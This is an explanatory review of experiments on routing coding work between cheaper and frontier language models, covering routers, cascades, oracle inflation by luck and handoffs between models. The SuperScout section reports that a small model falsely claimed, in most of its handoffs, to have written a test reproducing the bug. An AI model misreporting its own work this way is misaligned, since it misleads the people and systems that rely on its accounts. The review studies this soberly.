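A useful router has to separate easy requests from hard ones, and it can fail to do this even when its predictions are accurate on average. *Smart Model Routing* gives the example of a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and a frontier model that is right 99% of the time. A router that predicts a 90% chance of success for every request is correct on average about the cheap model, but does no better than choosing between the models at random. To reach 98% accuracy, it has to send 89% of requests to the frontier model. Even if the frontier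 model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, this saves only about 11% compared with using the frontier model for everything.

In a cascade, the gate checks the first model's answer to judge whether it failed. If two models each solve half of all tasks and their failures are independent, splitting the tasks between them at random also solves half. But if a perfect gate passes only the first model's failures to the second, the second solves half of those, and the total rises to 75%.

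### Looking at the first steps

A team can let the cheaper model take a few steps and then decide whether to switch, rather than choosing a model from the bug report or waiting for a finished patch. Son and colleagues prove that seeing those steps never makes an ideal routing decision worse.

Let U₁ be the value of giving a task to the cheaper model and U₂ the value of giving it to the frontier model, each after subtracting the model's cost. Let Z be everything the router can see. An ideal router always chooses the model with the higher expected value given Z, so the average value of its decisions is

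V(Z) = E[ max( E[U₁ | Z], E[U₂ | Z] ) ],

where E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "given". The theorem states that V is at least as high when Z includes both the task description and the cheaper model's first steps as when it includes only the description. The reason is that an ideal router can ignore information that doesn't help.

In an invented example, half of a team's bugs are typos and half need changes throughout the code, but the bug reports look the same. The cheaper model is worth 80 cents on a typo and 10 cents on a large change, while the frontier model is worth 50 cents on either. With only the reports to go on, the router always chooses the frontier model, because the cheaper one is worth an average of 45 cents. If the first few steps reveal which kind of bug it is, the router can use the cheaper model for typos and the frontier model for the rest, which raises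 the average to 65 cents.

More generally, the proof shows that the extra information is worth half of the increase it produces in the average size of the gap between the two models. In the example, the cheaper model is 30 cents better on typos and 40 cents worse on large changes, and the two kinds of task are equally common. If the router can't distinguish them, the average gap is 5 cents. If it can, the average size of the gap is 35 cents, so the information is worth 15 cents. If the steps would never change the router's choice, they add no value.

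However, the theorem leaves out the price of the steps, since U₁ and U₂ are the same whether or not the router waits. The steps add no expense when the cheaper model goes on to finish the job, because it had to take them anyway. But when the router switches, the frontier model starts again and the team has paid for steps it doesn't use. This happens on half the bugs in the example, so if the steps cost 10 cents, they reduce the average gain from 15 cents to 10. If they cost more than 30 cents, the router should decide from the report alone. Son and colleagues do count this expense in their experiment.

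The theorem also applies only to an ideal router, which has the true expected values. A trained router has to estimate those values, and its estimates from the steps can be wrong. In one of the tests by Son and colleagues, with GPT-5 mini as the cheaper model, routers given one to four steps scored between 0.48 and 0.55 for cost-efficiency, while a router given only the description scored 0.63. On this scale, 1 means matching the frontier model's success rate at the cheaper model's cost. The steps did help on SWE-bench Verified, so whether they are worth paying for depends on the tasks as well as the price.

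## Experiments that choose a model before work begins

Researchers have tested many routers, from lookup tables to trained language models, that pick a model for a coding task before work begins. Several did no better than using one well-chosen model for every task.

### Choosing, checking and remembering

*Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test bed called CodeRouterBench, built from about 10,000 tasks in existing benchmarks. Nearly all are single-turn tasks, in which a model gives one answer and can't run anything. They cover nine kinds of work, such as fixing a bug, completing a function or writing tests. Zhou and colleagues ran eight models from early 2026 on every task and saved the scores and costs, so they could test any router by looking up the results of the models it chose. They used about 7,000 of the single-turn tasks to develop routers and 2,919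 to test them.

The first experiment measured how much a router gains from better information. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a router with only the task and a short description of each model, earned an average score of 41.4 out of 100. Random choice scored 38.8, and always using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.8. When Sonnet also saw each model's average score on each kind of task, it scored 47.7. A lookup table that sends each kind of task to the model with the best record scored 47.5, so Sonnet's reasoning added almost nothing to the statistics. Skill at coding didn't help with routing either. Opus was the best coder of the eight models on average, but as a router without the statistics it scored 39.3, the lowest of any model in that role. The instructions told these routers to prefer cheaper models of comparable quality, so they lost some of their points in exchange for lower costs.

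ACRouter, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, collects this kind of information as it works. Suppose a user asks for tests for a date parser. ACRouter first finds up to ten similar tasks in its memory, each stored with the model used, its score and its cost. A small language model uses these records, the lookup table and some fixed rules to pick a model. ACRouter then runs the chosen model's answer in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. It checks whether the code is valid and passes any tests included in the request, and gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. It stores the result, so a failure on the date parser counts against that model the next time a similar request arrives. ACRouter doesn't try the other seven models on the same request, so one unlucky failure could make it avoid a good model for a while.

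| Way of choosing | Single-turn score | Single-turn cost | Agent tasks solved | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task oracle | 57.0 | $6.95 | 75.9% | $32.71 |
| ACRouter | 50.0 | $13.21 | 62.5% | $52.97 |
| Lookup table | 47.5 | $12.89 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Four trained classifiers | 46.2 to 47.3 | $7.46 to $7.69 | 8.9% to 21.4% | $9.50 to $16.79 |
| Always Opus 4.6 | 43.8 | $34.02 | 57.1% | $89.28 |
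| Random choice | 38.8 | $15.64 | 31.3% | $36.76 |

On single-turn tasks, ACRouter scored six points higher than Opus at about 40% of the cost. The classifiers are small programs that learned from the development tasks which model suits which request. They scored almost as high as the lookup table at about 60% of its cost.

ACRouter's lead over the lookup table is less certain. The table sends algorithm problems and bug fixes to GLM-5, which had the best record on both. But GLM-5 had no recorded result for about 15% of tasks, and each missing result counted as zero in the test. Its score on algorithm problems fell from 47.2 in development to 26.5 in the test. If GLM-5 had matched its development scores on both kinds of work, the lookup table would have scored about 51, slightly above ACRouter. ACRouter would also have gained on any tasks it sent to GLM-5, so it isn't clear which method chooses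 better. Its memory may mainly have helped it avoid a model that often returned nothing, which is useful in practice but is a different skill from matching models to tasks.

### The same routers on agent tasks

The agent tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, FeatureBench and two other benchmarks. They require the model to work in a real project over many turns, which none of the routers had been trained on. ACRouter solved 62.5% of the tasks and Opus 57.1%. Zhou and colleagues report 176 tasks, but most of their percentages don't match any whole number of tasks out of 176 and do match one out of 112. Their totals for the score lost against the oracle also fit 112. If there were 112 tasks, ACRouter solved 70 and Opus 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

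On the agent tasks, the four classifiers did worse than random choice. They had learned from short tasks that mid-priced models usually do well enough, and they apparently kept choosing those models for long jobs. The weakest classifier solved 8.9% of the agent tasks for $9.50. Qwen3-Max alone solved the same share for $9.58, so that classifier probably sent nearly every task to Qwen3-Max. A router trained on chat-style coding questions can therefore do worse than random choice on agent tasks, even if it scores well on the questions.

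The test may understate how well the cheaper models perform, and therefore how well the classifiers chose. Kimi K2.5 solved only 18.8% of the agent tasks, although it solved 56% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro when NS and colleagues tested it. In the CodeRouterBench runs, Kimi produced a patch that could be applied to the project on just 27% of tasks, and it stopped after an average of 12 calls, well short of the 40-step limit. It seems to have failed mostly because it didn't deliver a usable patch in this harness, before the quality of its repairs could be tested.

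In a later run with a newer setup, GPT-5.4 alone solved 132 of 176 agent tasks (75.0%) for $41.04, a larger share than ACRouter solved and at a lower cost. GPT-5.4 was already one of the eight models ACRouter could choose, but it must have scored below 57.1% in the original results, because Opus was the strongest single model in them. The oracle's 75.9% still comes from the older runs and would probably rise with the new one included, so GPT-5.4's score doesn't show that it nearly reaches the limit of what routing can do. But the jump does show that rerunning the candidate models on their own, in a setup that suits them, can help more than building a better router.

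The dollar figures for agents are rough. Zhou and colleagues couldn't see how often the providers' cache discounts applied, so they priced all text at the full rate. This overstates the cost of long sessions most.

### Exploring the code first

NS and colleagues built SuperScout, in which a small model examines the project before a router chooses which model does the repair. They call this "scrouting", from scouting and routing.

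The small model, with 7 billion parameters, explores the project for up to 40 turns and writes a handoff of about a page. The handoff includes the files that probably need changing, a test meant to reproduce the bug, the searches that found nothing useful and any other notes. For the web shop's comma bug, it might name the export module and include a test containing "Lopez, Ana". SuperScout then runs the test on the unrepaired code. A test that reproduces the bug must fail on that code, so SuperScout deletes any test that passes, along with the claim that it works.

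The router then estimates each of four models' chance of solving the task by comparing it with tasks that the model has solved or failed before. The comparison uses the text of the report and the small model's internal activity after it has explored the code. The router picks the cheapest model with an estimated chance of at least 30%. That model receives the report and what is left of the handoff.

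| Arrangement | Solved, of 266 | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|
| SuperScout, with router | 159 | $0.230 |
| Always Kimi K2.5, with handoff | 159 | $0.227 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 158 | $1.274 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 149 | $0.190 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 139 | $1.091 |

SuperScout solved as many tasks as Opus, the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solve. That cost includes the small model's computing time, $1.13 for all 266 tasks. Kimi alone cost even less per solve, but SuperScout solved ten more tasks for about $8 more, or roughly 80 cents per additional task.

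The router didn't improve this result. It sent 263 of the 266 tasks to Kimi and three to Gemini 3 Flash, and sending every task to Kimi with the handoff solved just as many. The router averages two predictions of Kimi's chance of solving a task, and one of them was never below 40%, so Kimi nearly always cleared the 30% threshold. A threshold of 50% would have moved 142 tasks to more expensive models. NS and colleagues didn't run those models with handoffs on those tasks, so they know only that the number of tasks solved would have been between 94 and 196.

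They credit the handoff instead, but the evidence for that is also weak. On the 263 tasks, Kimi solved 35 only with the handoff and 25 only without it. If the handoff made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. In a separate test on 99 newer bugs, the handoff raised the four models' average solve rate by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to +4.5). Three models improved and GPT-5.2, the strongest on those bugs, got worse, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The handoffs named on average 57% of the files that the human repair changed. That share was almost the same for the tasks SuperScout solved and those it failed, which is odd if the handoff helps by pointing to the right files.

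The experiment's firmest finding is therefore that Kimi came close to Opus at a much lower price. Even this depends on the setting, because the tasks come from three Python projects and Kimi reached the 50-call limit in 48% of its runs, compared with 17% for Opus.

The check on the handoffs also found that most of the small model's claims to have reproduced the bug were false. It made this claim in 249 of its 266 handoffs, but in 174 of those (70%) the test passed on the broken code. Only 50 tests (20%) failed as they should, and the other 25 didn't run properly. NS and colleagues never gave the repairing models an unfiltered handoff, so nobody knows how much harm the false claims would have done. Rerunning a test costs little compared with an agent session, so a team that passes notes between models has good reason to check such claims first.

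### Whether models solve different tasks

A router can save money even if the stronger model solves every task the cheaper one does. It can solve more tasks than the best single model only if other models solve some tasks that the best one fails.

NS and colleagues looked for such tasks in published results from three benchmarks. They found overlaps of 94% on SWE-bench Verified and 77% on SWE-bench Pro, which the break-even calculations used. The overlap was 91% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. When they compared only frontier models from different companies, the overlap was between 90% and 93%. They then trained several kinds of router on these results. None reliably beat always choosing the strongest model, with results ranging from 0.6 percentage points worse to 1.0 better.

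High overlap can be a side effect of high scores, because a model that solves 80% of all tasks will solve about 80% of any random selection. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, a study of 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Among the leading entries, the stronger of two systems typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected from scores alone. On SWE-bench Pro, the best model in the audit by NS and colleagues solved only 45% of the tasks, so an overlap of 77% is also far more than scores alone would produce.

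Choosing the right entry for each task could still solve more tasks than the best single entry. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two leading entries each solved 396 of 500 tasks, and together they solved 414. The top ten together solved 449. These entries differ in harness (the software around the model) as well as in model, so the extra tasks may owe as much to the harness as to the model.

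In CodeRouterBench, by contrast, Opus 4.6 led on three of the nine kinds of single-turn work, and other models led on the six listed below. The scores come from the development tasks.

| Kind of work | Best model | Its score | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Qwen3-Max | 82.7 | 39.2 |
| Algorithm design | GLM-5 | 47.2 | 25.4 |
| Data science | Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | 14.2 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 60.7 |
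| Bug fixing | GLM-5 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Explaining code | Kimi K2.5 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

Only the first two leads are large. Zhou and colleagues had no exact way to score answers on the test-writing task, so they used an indirect measure and a language model as judge. Opus and Sonnet both scored about 39 on that task while GPT-5.4 scored 76, so the gap may partly reflect how Claude models present their tests. The lead in algorithm design is more reliable, because programs ran and scored those answers.

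The two sets of results are largely compatible. The SWE-bench benchmarks consist mostly of repairs to existing projects, and general ability seems to determine which models succeed at them. CodeRouterBench mixes short tasks of very different kinds, so models that specialize in one kind can be useful. But the specialists did poorly on CodeRouterBench's own agent tasks. Qwen3-Max, the best at writing tests, solved 9%, and GLM-5, the best at algorithms, solved 29%. A team that uses a coding agent to fix bugs can therefore expect little benefit from mixing models of similar strength. A lookup table built on a team's own results might help if the team has many short requests of different kinds.

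In CodeRouterBench, the per-task oracle solved about 85 of the 112 agent tasks and Opus solved 64. Other models therefore solved about 21 tasks that Opus failed, which still seems to favour routing for agents, although part of that difference is luck.

### How luck inflates the oracle

Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and their successes are independent. A researcher runs each model once on every task and counts the task as solved by the oracle if either model succeeds. Both models fail on a quarter of the tasks on average, so the oracle scores 75%. A router that has to choose before seeing the results can't average more than 50%, because whichever model it picks has a 50% chance.

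Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances that each model solves a given task. The best that any router committed to one model can achieve on that task is

R = max(p₁, p₂, …),

while the chance that at least one of several independent runs succeeds is

U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If two models each succeed on 50% of tasks, R is 50% and U is 75%. With eight such models, the number in CodeRouterBench, R is still 50% but U is 99.6%. R and U are equal only if some model is certain to succeed or all but the best are certain to fail. The formula for U assumes that the models succeed or fail independently. If the two models always succeeded and failed on the same tasks, the oracle would score 50%, and if each succeeded exactly where the other failed, it would score 100%.

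A cascade with a reliable check can gain those points, but it needs more than one run to do so. The runs needn't come from different models. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) tested models on 500 competition mathematics problems, with 30 runs per model. Running one small reasoning model three times produced at least one right answer on about 98% of problems, about the same as running three different models once each. For one pair of models, the oracle's score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which of the 30 runs Chen counted. A perfect choice between those two models would have gained only about 0.6 points over always using the better one. Two of the three models already solved 96% of the problems, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect on harder work.

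Averaging several runs reduces the luck but doesn't remove it. If three identical models each have a 50% chance of completing a task and a researcher runs each one three times, the model with the best record will have succeeded in about 73% of its runs on average, but it would still succeed only half the time in future runs.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Martian, which sells model routing, argue in *The Capability Frontier* that real differences between models remain after correcting for luck. They ran 21 models from 2025 or earlier ten times each on 16 benchmarks and found that luck raised the oracle's accuracy by up to 8.7%. After the correction, the oracle still scored 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 40.8% for the best single model, and 96.0% compared with 85.5% on an agent version of the LiveBench coding tasks. The correction is an estimate. In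 their simulations, the simplest version needed about 50 runs per task to be accurate, so with ten runs they had to rely on more complicated statistical models of how the effect of luck declines with more runs. The title's claim that benchmarks miss 82% of performance covers more than routing, because it includes the gain from running models repeatedly and picking the best answer with a perfect, free judge.

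Even if the differences are real, a router has to detect them from the request. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, mostly of general questions. The best routers all scored about the same, between 10 and 30 points below the oracle. One of the best simply picks the model that did well on similar past questions. Training on ten times as much data, with larger and better-tuned text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The routers had mostly learned which models are good overall, and they failed on questions where a usually weaker model was right.

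Lu and colleagues tested whether luck explained the gap by running each model ten times and counting it as correct if most of its answers were right. About 93% of the gap remained. This method removes only part of the luck, because a model that is right six times in ten counts as always right. Still, the result suggests that much of the gap on those benchmarks reflects real differences that the routers couldn't detect from the question.

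In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested routers that chose among eight small models on four general benchmarks. The best router captured between 7.5% and 14.4% of the oracle's advantage over the best single model. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best of the 11 selection rules they chose in advance was no better than one fixed model. None of the models was a coding agent, so the percentages may not apply to coding agents. But the result is consistent with those on SWE-bench, where routers that read only the bug report failed to beat the strongest model.

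### Tests by companies

LiteLLM compared its own automatic router with sending every request to Claude Opus 5. The router uses fixed rules to score each request's complexity, then sends it to Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. On 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, routing cost 40% less than using Opus 5 alone, and its pass rate was 91.8%, compared with 94.5% for Opus 5.

The savings came mostly from short requests. On 40 school mathematics problems, the router saved 81% and got as many right as Opus. On 40 short programming exercises, it saved 65% and got one more right than Opus. But on 20 repository tasks from SWE-bench Lite, it saved only 21% and passed 15, while Opus passed 17. Per passing answer, the saving was about 11%. Those 20 tasks accounted for more than half the cost of running all 220 prompts on Opus, so an average percentage saving over many short prompts doesn't reliably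 predict the saving for a team that spends mostly on repository work.

The repository result is weak evidence of quality. A difference of two tasks in 20 could be chance, and LiteLLM had a language model grade the answers without running the project's tests. The model compared the files, functions and sketched change in each answer with the repair the project had merged. LiteLLM also simulated the router on 993 real conversations containing a lot of code. The router sent 53% of them to Opus and saved 20%, but LiteLLM didn't measure the quality of the answers.

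LiteLLM can keep a whole conversation on the model chosen for its first message, which preserves the cache. A one-line follow-up to a hard question then goes to the expensive model too.

In *Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks*, Becker and Garg (2026) describe a router that their company, Applied Compute, trained to choose among Nemotron 3 Ultra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for repository work. They ran each model three times on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nemotron solved 71.0% on average, GPT-5.5 77.6% and Opus 83.4%, while the oracle reached 89.0%. Some of the oracle's lead is due to luck, because each model had only three runs.

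The router is a small open-weight model that can search the project with read-only commands before it picks a model. In training, it earned a point only for picking the cheapest of the models with the best record on that task. When Becker and Garg also gave half a point for picking an equally successful but more expensive model, the router learned to choose Opus every time, because Opus was often among the best.

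On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the router solved about 76%, which the paper describes as the quality of GPT-5.5 for about 25% less money. Nemotron cost about 39 cents a task, and GPT-5.5 and Opus each cost roughly three times as much, so a 25% saving on GPT-5.5 puts the router at about 88 cents. The comparison with Opus is more important. For the same money, a team could send a random 63% of its tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron, and solve about 79%. The costs are approximate and the router's score comes from a smaller set of tasks, so the router may not be worse than this random mix, but the published figures don't show that it is better.

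The patterns that Becker and Garg found in the runs may be more useful than the router. Nemotron did well on narrow reports that name a function and describe the expected behaviour in a sentence or two. Of the 24 tasks on which it beat both other models, 19 were of this kind. Opus sometimes failed on them by inventing tests or doubting a correct repair. It was worth its higher price on three kinds of bug:

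- bugs that turn on the finer rules of the Python language
- parsers that have to follow an outside specification
- complaints that two parts of a program behave inconsistently, if the function in question appears in more than two files

The router can check the last condition with a single search, which is one advantage of letting it see the code.

Several plausible signals did not help choose a model. Error traces appeared about equally often in reports that suited each model. The reports on which Opus did best were shorter than the median, so a long report is no reason to choose it. Becker and Garg found no rule for when to use GPT-5.5, which was the sole best model on only 22 of the 497 tasks and won 18 of those by a single run out of three.

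## Experiments that start with a cheap model and escalate

Most routers that choose a model from the bug report alone have failed to beat one well-chosen model. A cascade runs the cheaper model first and escalates to a stronger one based on a signal from that attempt, such as a failed test or a long running time. Its performance depends heavily on how well the signal separates good attempts from bad ones, and some experiments use a signal that a working team wouldn't have.

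### A simulated cascade on SWE-bench Verified

In the AMD study comparing GLM-4.7-Flash with the larger GLM-4.7, Zhou and colleagues also used the recorded runs to simulate a cascade. The simulation covered the 466 tasks with complete records from both models. If Flash had produced a patch within a time limit and the patch passed the benchmark's tests, the cascade stopped. Otherwise, it added the recorded GLM-4.7 run, which had started from the original code. Zhou and colleagues tried time limits of up to 120 minutes and measured compute in GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors the model occupied.

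| Arrangement | Tasks solved | GPU-hours | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 alone | 71.2% | 2,585 | 41.6 minutes |
| Cascade, 120-minute limit for Flash | 73.4% | 2,160 | 84.5 minutes |
| Router given the true difficulty labels | 73.4% | 2,122 | not reported |

The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than GLM-4.7 alone, and the router used 17.9% fewer. For several reasons, the simulation doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a simple timeout works nearly as well as an ideal router and spares a team from training one.

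The cascade decided whether to escalate using the same hidden tests that scored the result, which a team fixing a new bug doesn't have. With those tests and the 120-minute limit, the cascade solves every task that either model solved, so the design guaranteed the finding that it lost no accuracy compared with GLM-4.7 alone. Some of Flash's bad patches would pass a team's own tests, including some on tasks that GLM-4.7 would have solved.

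The rise from 71.2% to 73.4% amounts to ten tasks, but the cascade had two attempts at them, while GLM-4.7 had one. Letting GLM-4.7 retry the tasks it failed might have gained as many, though at a higher cost.

The timeout also had little effect on which tasks escalated, because the best limit, 120 minutes, was already the maximum for every run in the study. The test verdict decided which tasks moved up. Waiting for Flash was worthwhile because it used so little compute. The published totals imply that GLM-4.7 ran on eight GPUs, which puts its average run at about 5.5 GPU-hours, while Flash apparently ran on one. Running Flash for another hour therefore saves compute on average if it has more than roughly an 18% chance of producing a fix. However, the average task took twice as long as with GLM-4.7 alone. A 30-minute limit would have brought the average down to 65.5 minutes but saved less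 compute.

The difficulty labels record how long a person would need, not which model will succeed, so the router was not a per-task oracle. It sent the 38 hardest tasks straight to GLM-4.7 and handled the other 428 as the cascade did, trying Flash first with the same gate and escalation. The only difference was that it skipped Flash on those 38 tasks, which saved 38 GPU-hours. A per-task oracle would skip every attempt that Flash was going to fail. If Flash used one processor, its attempts took about 440 GPU-hours, so skipping the failed ones could have raised the saving from 16% to as much as a third. Not running GLM-4.7 on the tasks that neither model solved would have saved more.

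Even with a perfect gate, the saving was smaller than the break-even rule predicts. On the same assumption about processors, Flash used about 17% as many GPU-hours per task as GLM-4.7 and solved up to 46% of the tasks, which would give a saving of up to 29%. The actual saving was smaller because the tasks that Flash failed took GLM-4.7 longer than its average task. About two-thirds of the GPU-hours saved came from tasks that would take an engineer under 15 minutes. On the longer tasks combined, the cascade saved only 8.5%.

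### More attempts or a second model

Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, ran the control missing from the simulation by giving the first model extra attempts. The tasks were the 225 short exercises of Aider Polyglot, a benchmark in six programming languages. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model running on a single workstation, made up to four fast tries at each exercise with its reasoning switched off, and received the test output after every failure. Hudes varied what happened after these tries.

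| After four fast tries | Exercises solved, of 225 |
|---|---|
| Six more fast tries | 205 |
| Four tries by the same model with reasoning on | 215, 216 and 217 in three runs |
| Two tries with reasoning on, then two by a second model | 219 in both runs |

Repeating the same kind of attempt soon became less effective. In one run, the success rate of fast tries fell from 60% on the second try to 20% on the fourth, then rose to 46% on the first try with reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from changing how the same model worked. The second model solved two of the eight exercises that reached it in one run and five of eleven in the other. Hudes finds no clear benefit from the second model, because repeated runs of the same setup also differed by a few exercises.

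The second model was a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so the experiment is weak evidence about escalating to a frontier model. It does suggest raising the reasoning effort before changing models, and Sun and colleagues found the same when they retried failed tasks at a higher setting. When Hudes repeated one setup exactly, the second run solved four exercises that the first had missed, or 1.8% of the total. In the GLM simulation, Flash added ten tasks, or 2.1%. The benchmarks differ, but a gain of that size could come from running the same model again.

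### A gate weaker than the final tests

Hudes, like Zhou and colleagues, used the same tests to decide when to escalate and to score the results. Berlanga used different tests for each purpose in *A Contextual Bandit for Cheap-vs-Expensive Code Generation*, a Stanford course project. The tasks were 542 short Python programs from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend two older benchmarks with many more tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model on local hardware, wrote each program first. If the program failed the older tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a new one. Berlanga then used the extended tests to score the program the cascade kept.

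| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Sonnet alone | Cascade | Sent to Sonnet | Share of Sonnet's full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 79.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| MBPP+ | 72.5% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 17.7% | 22.9% |

The cascade matched Sonnet at about a fifth of the cost, counting the local model as free. If each Qwen program cost a tenth as much as a Sonnet program, the cascade's shares of Sonnet's cost would rise to 29% and 33%. Sonnet's bill for all 542 programs was only 75 cents.

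These results let us estimate two rates that the earlier cost formula had to assume. If every program that failed the older tests also failed the extended ones, the gate caught 71% of Qwen's failures on HumanEval+ and 64% on MBPP+. Sonnet then repaired 84% of the programs it received on HumanEval+ and 56% on MBPP+. Both rates are well above those assumed earlier for repository bugs, but short exercises are the favourable case because a few tests can cover most of what the program must do. Sonnet also cost about 30% more on the escalated programs than on its average program, so here too the stronger model received the more expensive work.

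Berlanga then tried to improve on the simple rule by training a router with 0.8 billion parameters, which used the task, Qwen's program and the visible test result to decide whether to escalate. On a separate set of 427 programs, with Qwen 3.7 Max as the strong model, the best of five versions passed 96.1% at 22% of the strong model's cost. The simple rule, which escalated whenever a single visible test failed, passed 95.8% at 26%. But the trained router was less dependable. When Berlanga moved one version to HumanEval+ and MBPP+, it escalated only 2.6% of the programs. Even after Berlanga reset its threshold on half of those programs, it didn't beat the simple rule once cost was taken into account. Routers given only the task did worse, so for short programs the useful information came from running the code.

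### Predicting failure from the first steps

A repository may have no test that covers the bug, and waiting for a finished patch takes time. SWE-Router, which Son and colleagues built alongside their theorem, chooses between models after the cheaper one has taken a few steps, such as listing files and searching the code. The main version uses three steps. A trained model with 7 billion parameters uses the issue and those steps to predict whether the cheaper model will solve the task. The cheaper model continues if the prediction is above a threshold; otherwise, Gemini 3 Pro starts again from the issue.

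The cheaper model was either DeepSeek V3.2, which solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified at 4.5 cents a task, or GPT-5 mini. Son and colleagues trained a predictor for each on about 1,700 runs on artificial bugs and on 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They kept the other 100 for testing.

Their measure, Route-AUC, covers all thresholds. Each threshold gives one combination of cost and solve rate, and together these form a curve. Son and colleagues rescale both axes so that the cheaper model alone sits at (0, 0) and Gemini alone at (1, 1), then take the area under the curve. A router that matched Gemini's solve rate at the cheaper model's cost would score 1. Random splitting gives the straight line between the two corners, and the area under it is 0.5. The paper gives that line a value of 0, but several of its predictors that barely beat guessing scored about 0.5, so 0.5 seems to be the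 right reference point.

| What the router reads | DeepSeek V3.2, then Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 mini, then Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only, best simple classifier | 0.476 | 0.565 |
| Issue only, 7B predictor | 0.627 | 0.549 |
| Issue and one step | 0.768 | 0.702 |
| Issue and two steps | 0.780 | 0.703 |
| Issue and three steps | 0.750 | 0.694 |
| Issue and four steps | 0.718 | 0.709 |

The best result, 0.780, is 15.3 points above the score of the same predictor with the issue alone. DeepSeek and Gemini differ by eight percentage points on the full benchmark, so the whole vertical scale represents about eight tasks out of 100. The 15.3-point gain is therefore only about one more solved task per 100, on average, at a given cost. For GPT-5 mini, the gain over the best alternative is about two tasks.

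The steps didn't help the predictor tell success from failure, either. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For DeepSeek, the predictor scored 0.620 with the issue alone and between 0.596 and 0.605 with the steps. Son and colleagues suggest that the router learned where the two models complement each other, which AUROC wouldn't capture. That may be so, but the result could also be due to chance. On the artificial bugs, the steps lowered GPT-5 mini's score and made almost no difference for DeepSeek.

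### Starting over or continuing

In SWE-Router, Gemini restarts the task without any of the cheaper model's work. Son and colleagues chose this partly because they could use recorded Gemini runs in place of restarts, whereas testing a continuation would mean paying for new runs. They also expect a strong model that reads a weaker one's reasoning to adopt its mistakes.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested the second reason directly in *The Handoff Tax* (2026). They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger model took over at one of seven points. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the cheaper model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had. The figures below are averages over those points and cover only tasks that the cheaper model hadn't finished when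 the stronger one took over.

| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | Luna and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Stronger model starts over | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
| Stronger model continues, with the full conversation | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Stronger model continues, with the edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |

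For the Claude pair, continuing from the full conversation cost nearly twice as much as starting over and solved fewer tasks. This may be because Opus still took about 27 steps after the switch, compared with 31 when it worked alone, and also had to process Haiku's long conversation. Sol took only about seven steps after the switch instead of 17, which made continuing cheaper than restarting. But it solved far fewer tasks, perhaps because it relied too heavily on Luna's work. In both pairs, the stronger model did better when given the edited files without the earlier conversation.

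The restart figures are based on the assumption that the stronger model would do exactly as well as in its separate run. Ganz and colleagues also switched models at preset points rather than after signs of trouble, so the cheaper model would have solved many of these tasks itself. The work handed to the stronger model would presumably be worse after a real failure, which strengthens the case for a restart. Hudes saw a similar pattern with a single model, which solved 222 and 219 exercises when the conversation was cleared before the reasoning tries, compared with 215 to 217 when its failed attempts stayed in the conversation.

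### Revising, replanning or escalating

CodeRescue, a router trained by He and colleagues, chooses what to do when a program written by the cheap model, GPT-5.4 nano, fails a test. It can escalate to GPT-5.4, have nano revise the program ("reflect"), or have nano start again with a new plan ("replan"). The router receives the problem and the error but not the failed program. The tasks come from five collections of programming problems.

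| Response to a failure | Failures repaired | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always reflect | 27.5% | 0.12 cents |
| Always replan | 45.3% | 0.16 cents |
| Always escalate | 68.6% | 0.72 cents |
| Router on a limited budget | 71.7% | 0.26 cents |
| Router without a budget limit | 81.7% | 0.55 cents |

On the limited budget, the router repaired slightly more failures than always escalating did, at 35% of the cost. A simpler router that chose only between cheap repair and escalation repaired 63.6% of failures for about the same cost. Changing the budget doesn't require retraining, because the system subtracts a cost penalty from each option's score, and a larger penalty shifts choices towards the cheap options.

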